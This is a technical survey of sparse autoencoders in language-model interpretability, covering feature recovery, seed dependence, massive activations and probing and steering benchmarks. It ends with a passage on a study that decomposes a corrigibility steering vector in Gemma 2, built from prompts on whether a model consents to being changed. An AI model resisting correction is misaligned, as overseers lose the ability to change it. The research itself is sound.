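The one-layer model is also an unusually favourable case because the path from its MLP to the output is simple. Each latent has a direct, nearly linear effect on the logits, so the team could interpret it both by what activates it and by which tokens it promotes. In a deeper model, a latent in an early layer may act mainly through later nonlinear layers, and its logit weights can leave out most of its effect. Bricken and colleagues add that the linear output may itself make linear features more likely, so the results might not carry over to deeper models, though they were encouraged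 that others had already found interpretable latents in models with several layers. Attention may also have superposition, but they knew of no clear example of a similar method working there.

Even for this small model, the dictionaries were incomplete. Larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer latents, with no sign of a limit. Scaling up would also take a lot of compute. For an MLP with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters, and learning rare features might require training it on much of the language model's training text.

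Anthropic wrote in its summary that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science", but the open problems that Bricken and colleagues listed give less reason for optimism. They had no systematic way to recognise a good latent, and no satisfactory measure of how much of a model a set of latents explains. They also expected that even a complete dictionary would have far too many small parts to analyse by hand, and that researchers would still lack a method for combining them into an account of the whole model.

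## Cunningham et al.: features in Pythia language models

In December 2022, ten months before the Anthropic study, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tested SAEs on data whose true features they knew. An SAE can reconstruct its data with a low training loss without finding the directions that generated it, and they expected this might happen.

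They drew 512 random directions of length 1 in a space of 256 dimensions and built each data vector from a few of them, with random strengths. About five directions were active at a time, according to Robert Huben's explanation of the work, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score a dictionary $D$ against the true directions $G$, the team found the most similar learned direction for each true one and averaged the similarities:

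$$\text{MMCS}(G, D) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{f \in D} \cos(g, f).$$

A score of 1 means that the SAE found every true direction. The SAE scored close to 1 over a range of L1 coefficients spanning almost a factor of ten, which slightly surprised the team. When the coefficient was too low, the SAE reconstructed its input well but learned the wrong directions. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as true features still recovered nearly all of them. Several people replicated the result, and *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* lists Trenton Bricken, later the first author of the Anthropic study, among them.

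A real network has no $G$ to compare against, so the team looked for other signs that an SAE has the right settings. On the toy data, dead latents appeared once the dictionary had more latents than there were features. The reconstruction error stayed almost flat across the range of penalties that worked. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed with one another, which would be unlikely if they were wrong, because incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways. None of these signs appeared clearly when the team trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions.

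Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected those SAEs were undertrained. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features for a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, because many people read too much into it. The loss also mistakenly divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty in larger dictionaries and made good settings harder to find. As Sharkey remembers it, Logan Smith noticed this while working on the next project, which Sharkey supervised.

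### The Pythia models and the tied design

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published the results of that project in September, a few weeks before Anthropic's, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The ICLR 2024 version lists the authors in a different order, so the paper is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). The team trained SAEs on two open language models, Pythia-70M (6 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream) and Pythia-410M (24 layers and 1,024 dimensions). They worked mainly on the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues used the neurons of a single MLP.

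Their SAE uses one matrix $M$ for both encoding and decoding:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c.$$

Each row of $M$ has length 1 and belongs to one latent. The inner product of the row with $x$ determines whether the latent fires, and the same row is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The team expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that represents it. Using one direction for both also halves the memory the SAE needs and makes it clear which direction to interpret. The loss is again the squared error plus an L1 penalty with coefficient $\alpha$.

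The tied design makes it harder to get a latent's strength right. Suppose a latent needs a threshold of 0.5 to ignore interference, so its bias is $-0.5$. If its feature has strength 2 and nothing else is active, the latent outputs only 1.5. An untied encoder can use a row of length $\tfrac43$ and a bias of $-\tfrac23$, which keeps the threshold at 0.5 but outputs 2. The untied encoder's output would still be wrong at other strengths, but the tied encoder's is 0.5 too low at every strength above the threshold. A tied encoder also can't tilt its directions apart to separate similar latents, as the encoder in the Anthropic study learned to do. The team saw no loss of performance from tying on the residual stream, but saw some on MLP activations.

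The autoencoder also has no decoder bias, so if all activations share a common component, some latents have to stay on almost all the time to represent it.

The dictionary has $R$ times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Cunningham et al. tried values of $R$ from 0.5 to 8 on the residual stream. They used $R = 2$ for the main interpretability comparison, which gives 1,024 latents for Pythia-70M.

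Training used between 5 and 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one GPU. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by one of the co-authors, gives the amount of training data as 10 million tokens for his team and 8 billion for Anthropic. With so much less data, these SAEs were unlikely to learn rare features. The team also did not try to revive dead latents. But their models have several layers, so they could study how latents in one layer affect latents in the next.

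### Interpretability scores against four alternatives

The residual stream has no neurons, so a comparison with its coordinates shows little by itself. The team therefore compared the latents with four other sets of directions: the coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard ways of decomposing data. PCA finds orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. ICA looks for directions along which the data are least like a normal distribution. Neither can return more directions than the space has dimensions.

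The scores came from the usual automated procedure OpenAI had developed for neurons. The team cut one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded how strongly each latent fired on every token. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five of the 20 fragments that activated the latent most strongly. GPT-3.5 then predicted the latent's activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all.

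Individual latents vary a lot. Here are the first five in the dictionary for layer 1, in an order that has no significance:

| GPT-4's explanation (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

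A low score can come from a poor explanation as well as from a polysemantic latent. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a July 2023 post on an earlier stage of the project, describes a latent that GPT-4 explained as firing on the dollar sign. The latent scored 0.38. In one of its strongest examples it fired on "$", "€" and, most strongly, "£", so an explanation that mentioned currency symbols would probably have scored higher.

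Across 150 directions from each method, the latents in the early layers of Pythia-70M scored far higher on average than all four alternatives. The advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4 the latents were about level with ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they were barely better than the alternatives.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. SAEs may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may underrate the features there. Features in later layers can be more complex, and they are often easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given. Language models are also poor at detecting patterns that depend on the previous or next token. The team found a clearly meaningful latent in the last layer, described below, which favours the second explanation. However, they selected this latent themselves, and one example isn't enough to decide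 between the two explanations.

The choice of fragments affects the comparison too. In the July test on layer 2, the latents scored no higher than the coordinates when strong and random fragments were combined, but they beat the coordinates on each kind alone. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage full of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values" predicts high activation throughout that passage and low activation elsewhere, so the overall correlation is high even if the explanation can't predict any variation within the passage. With the later dictionaries, the latents beat the coordinates on the combined score and on random fragments alone, especially in early layers, though all scores on random fragments were much lower.

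The comparison may also be unfair because a latent fires only when its inner product with the activation exceeds a threshold, whereas a PCA direction counts as active for about half of all activations. To check this, the team limited PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as the SAE had on average. The difference in thresholds explained at most a small fraction of the latents' advantage. ICA was also slow to run, so the team fitted it to only about 4 million residual stream activations, which weakens that comparison further.

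The advantage in early layers looks real, but it isn't evidence for superposition, because dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well per latent as larger ones. High scores also don't show that the features came from training, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality metrics for random and trained models.

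### Changing the answer in a task about names

To test whether the latents affect the model's behaviour, the team used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a language model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already studied the task in GPT-2 small, and other researchers have since analysed it through a model's weights. The task suits a causal test because changing one name changes the correct answer and leaves the rest of the sentence almost unchanged.

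Cunningham and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the indirect object, for example with "Vanessa" in place of "Mary". They ran Pythia-410M on the sentence with "Vanessa" and saved the value of every latent at one layer. Then they ran the model on the sentence with "Mary", and at that layer changed a chosen set $F$ of latents to their saved values. At each position $i$ the residual stream became

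$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j,$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is the latent's value in the original sentence, $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ its saved value and $f_j$ its direction. This is called activation patching. The rest of the model ran as usual on the patched activations. The team measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those for the "Vanessa" sentence, which is zero when the two are identical.

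Cunningham et al. used an existing search algorithm, ACDC, to choose the order for patching the latents, so that each additional latent would usually bring the output closer to the target. The search averaged over 50 examples of the task. They ran it separately for the SAE's latents and the PCA directions, so that each set had an order chosen for it.

The number of latents needed depends on how close the output has to come to the target, so the result is a curve instead of a single count. In layer 11, near the middle of the model, patching a fairly small number of latents brought the output closer to the target than patching the same number of PCA directions. The total edit needed for the same effect was also smaller. A control dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty ($\alpha = 0$) did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage depends on sparsity.

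For a complete change of output, however, PCA does better. There are as many PCA directions as dimensions, so patching all of them replaces the whole activation with the one from the target sentence, and the divergence falls to zero. Patching every latent does not do this. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the original activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and $\bar{e}$ the same for the target activation $\bar{x}$. With all latents patched,

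$$x' = x + \hat{\bar{x}} - \hat{x} = \bar{x} - (\bar{e} - e).$$

The model still receives the old error $e$, including any information it contains about "Mary". Dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstruct less accurately, so their divergence levels off further from zero. The team's summary, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, mentions this limit.

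The experiment shows that a few latents can account for much of the difference between two names in this task. The team expects the same for similar tasks because they trained the dictionary on general text, but they tested only this one. PCA is a weak baseline, since its directions follow variance and need not correspond to separate names. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes a more demanding comparison, with dictionaries that researchers compute using knowledge of the task's relevant concepts.

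### A latent for closing parentheses

One latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M fires on text inside parentheses. Its effect on the output is easy to find because no layers follow it. When Cunningham et al. multiplied the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for the next token, the highest-scoring tokens were all versions of the closing parenthesis.

To find what activates the latent for closing parentheses, Cunningham et al. sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum in the dataset. They then removed each latent in the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and ranked these latents by how much removing them weakened the parenthesis latent. Repeating this for the strongest causes gave a tree that runs back through the layers. They interpret the earlier latents as detecting situations in which a parenthesis often closes,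 such as dates, acronyms and phrases.

Removing a latent here means lowering the activation only until the latent stops firing. With tied weights, subtracting $c f$ from $x$ brings a latent with direction $f$ and value $c = f \cdot x + b$ to zero, because $f$ has length 1. Removing everything along $f$ would subtract more, including the part below the threshold that the SAE treats as interference.

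The same kind of removal, applied to a latent that fires on apostrophes, lowered the score of the token "s" the most, which makes sense because "s" often follows an apostrophe. That latent doesn't fire on every apostrophe, and the dictionary has two others, one for contexts like "I'll" and one for contexts like "don't", much as Anthropic's dictionary had several latents for Arabic script.

The tree of causes is harder to interpret than the effect on the output. Many connected latents in successive layers have similar meanings and point in similar directions. A residual stream passes its contents forward unless a layer changes them, so removing a latent in layer 4 can weaken a similar latent in layer 5 even if layer 5 computes nothing new from it. Some links may therefore show information being carried forward, while others show a layer combining several causes into something new.

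The team also tried to find the links from the weights. They passed the direction of a layer 4 latent through the MLP that follows and compared the result with the latents in layer 5, but found no meaningful connections. They think this failed because a single direction is unlike any activation that the MLP normally receives. This is a serious problem because the MLP is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds 1, and two latents each contribute 0.6. Neither latent activates the neuron alone, but the two together do, so testing one direction at a time would miss both connections. The team did not see how to apply the method to attention at all, because what a head does also depends on the positions where the latents are active.

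Sharkey's later list of open problems includes this gap between features and the computations that connect them. He added that SAEs probably don't learn the features most relevant to what the network does, because they pick out separable directions in the activations, which may be too fine-grained.

### Reconstruction error and MLP layers

The SAEs leave out information that the model uses. Replacing the layer 2 activations with their reconstruction raised Pythia-70M's perplexity from 25 to 40, which added $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$ to the average loss per token. This is a large increase for one layer, and it means the interpretable latents describe only part of the activation.

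In their summary, the team said they had not found all the features. In preliminary work on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, they trained an SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, which reduced the increase in perplexity to 2.6 with about 60 latents active per token. Better training might remove the rest of the increase. But the model may not represent some features as directions, in which case no dictionary of this kind would capture them. The team also worried that the error might keep halving with every thousand latents added, so that no finite dictionary would be complete.

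On the Conjecture team's toy data, the error stayed nearly flat over the range of sparsity penalties that recovered the true features, then jumped. In the Pythia models, Cunningham and colleagues consistently found a smooth trade-off between error and sparsity instead. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations into sparse parts, but say that confirming it would need many more experiments.

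Results were weaker on the MLP layers. Many latents there still scored better than neurons, but a large number never fired. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score. This left fewer usable latents than neurons, so the dictionary couldn't represent superposition in full. The early layers were an exception.

Many latents died even without a sparsity penalty ($\alpha = 0$). The team thinks the nonlinearity leaves much of the MLP's activation space unused, so latents easily get stuck pointing where no activations occur. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive, and the team planned to reinitialise the dead ones in future work. Bricken and colleagues used both measures and ended with few dead latents, although their model had a single layer and they trained on hundreds of times more data.

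## Later tests of features found in activations

During 2024, researchers redesigned SAEs to reduce shrinkage and dead latents, and trained them on much larger models. The new designs reconstruct activations better, but tests since then have given mixed results on whether their latents are also the right ones.

### New designs and larger dictionaries

In the gated SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used separate calculations for which latents are active and how strong they are, so that the sparsity penalty does not cause shrinkage:

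$$f = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

A gated SAE computes each latent as the product of two factors. The first, the gate, is 1 if the latent is active and 0 otherwise, and the second gives its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's values before the threshold. Because the threshold is a step function and passes on no gradient, the loss includes an extra term that trains those values to reconstruct the activation too. The weight matrices for the two factors have rows that point in the same directions and differ only in length, so the gate adds few parameters. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs showed no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar fidelity. Raters, most of whom did not know which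 design they were looking at, found latents from the two designs about equally interpretable.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with the TopK rule, which let them choose L0 directly. At the same sparsity, their SAE reconstructed activations better than a ReLU SAE and about as well as a gated one. BatchTopK, another common design, loosens the rule by keeping the largest values across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU, also common, replaces the rule with a separate learned threshold for each latent.

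The OpenAI team trained its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in some of the team's runs. To prevent this, the team initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that uses dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead. In an earlier Anthropic SAE, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

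The reconstruction error fell roughly as a power law in the number of latents. But larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the curves fitted much better with a constant term, representing error that would remain however many latents the SAE had. Substituting the largest SAE's reconstruction into GPT-4 raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. On the older measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activations, the same SAE scores 98.2 per cent.

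### Recovery of known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of the Conjecture team's 2022 synthetic test. The earlier data had twice as many features as dimensions. The new data had 32 times as many, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data, though nobody could know these values in advance for a real model.

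When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones), found almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded, the data contained enough information to find the dictionary, so the other three failed because of how they train.

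In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs now explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can reconstruct well without them.

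An SAE can learn the correct feature directions and still give the wrong feature strengths. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simplified SAE with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. A matrix $W_p$ mixes the true features $x$ into an activation $W_p x$. They derived that the true directions minimise the loss if features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons. The SAE then estimates the feature strengths as $\text{ReLU}(W_p^\top W_p x)$, which can differ from $x$.

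Suppose one feature has an axis to itself and two others point in opposite directions along a second axis. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. No method could determine the true strengths from the activation alone, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 on the second axis produce the same point as 1.0 and 0.8.

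Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact when features are extremely sparse, so that almost every activation contains at most one. If the SAE also has as many latents as features, the solution is unique. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions. Most SAEs for language models are built to find far more. Without a sparsity penalty, a large enough SAE can also reconstruct every activation and still miss the true features. The theory therefore explains why sparsity helps, but it doesn't guarantee recovery for dictionaries of realistic size. As a partial remedy, the researchers give less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features, which made latents more monosemantic in their experiments.

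### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Bricken and colleagues had matched latents across two separately trained language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP of one model, Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and the two differed only in their starting weights.

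The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

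Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared.

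The unmatched latents fire less often and have lower explanation scores on average, but some are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fires on characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

So a single dictionary cannot be a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that it is better to treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space. Some of the differences between dictionaries may be in where they divide it. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual latents often do not recur, but the subspaces they span largely do.

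### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models, the latents the model depended on most were less reproducible than others. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

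They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain token positions. These values create attention sinks, tokens that attention heads attend to when no other token is more useful. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

A TopK SAE has many equally good ways to reconstruct such a direction. Suppose the component has length 10 along the first axis of a plane. One latent along that axis can represent it with a value of 10. Two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with a value of 8.33, also give $(10, 0)$, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK does not favour either solution as long as there are latents to spare, so different seeds learn different sets of latents. Removing the first latent of the pair leaves $(5,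 -6.67)$. The large second coordinate is an error that never occurs in normal use, and it damages the model's predictions, so both latents look very important. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that the part outside the main component accounted for 88 to 100 per cent of the rise in loss.

An L1 penalty would settle the choice, since the single latent costs 10 and the pair costs 16.7. When the researchers added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Dropping the penalty had cured shrinkage, but it had also removed a reason for separate runs to agree. The pattern across designs is clear, except in Gemma, where the main component is less dominant:

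| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

The numbers are the percentage of the 50 most important latents that recur in another run.

The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. If it accounts for 99 per cent of the variance and the SAE reproduces it perfectly, a total error of 0.3 per cent means that the SAE misses 30 per cent of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The size of this effect varies among public dictionaries. For Google's Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the reported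 error, while for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which normalise each activation first, the two are nearly equal.

The proposed fix is to subtract the main component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across seeds from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. It also reduced the error on the remaining variance. But across whole dictionaries, the share of latents that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was unstable, but most of the ordinary seed dependence remains.

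### Redundant latents

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested more than 600 SAEs and ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. They gave a language model an explanation of a latent and three passages on which it fired weakly, moderately and strongly, and asked the model to order the passages by activation strength. The model succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest, compared with one time in six for guessing. The gap between the two groups is statistically reliable but small, and gated and JumpReLU SAEs did not show it.

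The evidence for redundancy is stronger. Dominant latents belonged to 1.64 times as many pairs with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as the average active latent did (median over SAEs). Some of these pairs split one direction between two latents that fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the same next token, "aim", by a similar amount.

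Someone who read only the texts on which these two latents fire would describe them as separate features, but their effects on this prediction are nearly the same. Sharding differs from feature splitting in that it can occur within one dictionary and the contexts need not be meaningful subdivisions of the concept.

### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Explanation scores could still be useful if they were higher for features that a model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

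The researchers replaced the values in each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the token embedding matrices. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared. For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and scored 100 latents per SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a scorer then used the explanation to judge whether the latent had actually fired on marked tokens.

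In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. The control helps explain the overlap. Text is already sparse, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. A random network transforms a token's vector but doesn't erase the differences between tokens, so an SAE can still find easily explained latents for particular words, as one did in Bricken and colleagues' model with shuffled weights.

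A measure of how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens did distinguish trained networks from random ones. The spread stayed low in random models but grew in the later layers of trained models, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. The SAEs had therefore found something different in trained networks, though the average explanation score did not reflect it. This result also applies specifically to language models, since earlier work on chess models found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

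Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One baseline had a fixed random decoder and another a fixed random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The scores were close to those of full training:

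| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen baseline still has plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, if the scores measured how well an SAE recovers a model's features, training the dictionary freely should improve the scores by more than this. Small gains on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a new design finds better features.

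### Probing and steering

Practical tasks can test a dictionary even when the model's true features are unknown. If a dictionary captures concepts well, it should help to detect them or to control the model's output. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons that found dictionaries did not help with these tasks.

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one probe (a simple classifier) on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and another on an SAE's latents. They also tested unbalanced classes, scarce data and wrong labels, where a good set of concepts might have helped. The SAE probe did not do better in any of these settings. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which gives a classifier with access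 to the original an advantage.

Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods detect 500 concepts and steer a model's output towards them. Four simpler methods detected concepts better than the SAE. To steer with the SAE, they raised the value of the latent that best predicted a concept while the model wrote. A language model judged whether the answers were fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked better, and so did fine-tuning. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

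Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench had used SAEs badly. AxBench used latents with labels that a language model had written from examples, and it applied one steering strength to every latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums. They compared how often each latent fired in a post with the post's tags, ignoring tags with fewer than 50 posts. They then removed latents that scored low on a separate test of influence over the output, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and chose a steering strength for each pair.

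With these changes, steering Gemma-2-9B through an SAE came close to AxBench's result for LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and matched it on several forums. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The influence test helped only modestly, and sparser SAEs were not much better than denser ones, so the gain probably came mostly from better labels and individual steering strengths.

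Prompting still did better than SAE steering, despite the subtitle's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and the same SAE method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because AxBench sets the concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept those for which they had found a suitable latent. Prompting also did better with their labels than with AxBench's concepts, which suggests that their concepts were easier. Their result shows that a well-chosen latent can have the effect its label suggests, but not that an SAE will contain a usable latent for any given concept. Steering can also produce odd text. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

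### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think they concern the wrong task. In probing and steering, the researcher chooses the concept in advance, so labelled examples or a prompt are enough. An SAE has an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it produces a long list of candidates without needing labelled data. Their examples include finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, and what a language model represents while it adds two numbers or plans a line of verse.

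These two uses require different things from the dictionary. A concept that seems to predict clicks can be tested on new headlines, whether or not the language model uses it internally. An explanation of how a model adds numbers has to describe what the model uses internally, and a correct description of its activations may still miss that. For both uses, little can be concluded from a concept's absence from one dictionary, since a run with a different seed might have found it.

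Laboratories have kept publishing dictionaries despite the doubts. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, after its interpretability team had made SAE research a lower priority. The 2026 paper on Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, presents sparse features as tools for developing language models. Anthropic's 2025 work on the "biology" of a language model used transcoders instead of SAEs. Transcoders are sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, so they represent part of the computation between activations.

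## Steering vectors passed through a sparse autoencoder

A steering vector has as many coordinates as an activation, so an SAE will accept it as input, even though no SAE in the earlier sections trained on such vectors. Researchers usually make one from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question $x$, but one ends with an answer $y_+$ that shows a behaviour and the other with an answer $y_-$ that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between their activations $a$ at one layer:

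$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big[a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\big].$$

The subtraction cancels what the two prompts share, and the averaging reduces what is specific to a single question. Adding $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs tends to make the behaviour more common, and subtracting $v$ tends to make it less common.

A steering vector comes from activations but, like a weight, is the same for every input. An MLP with neuron activations $n$ writes $W_{\text{down}}\,n + b$ to the residual stream, so adding a steering vector $v$ there at every position is equivalent to a small edit to the weights that changes the bias from $b$ to $b + v$.

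### The experiment on Gemma 2

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) examines why SAEs describe these vectors badly. Its main example is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. In one question, the model is told that it will be less helpful to users who do not pay, and is asked whether it consents. The researchers used 290 pairs of prompts ending in "(A)" or "(B)" to make the vector and another 50 to test it.

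The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, and had 16,384 latents, of which 173 were active on average. Google trained these SAEs mostly on the model before instruction tuning, so the SAE was already slightly mismatched to the model.

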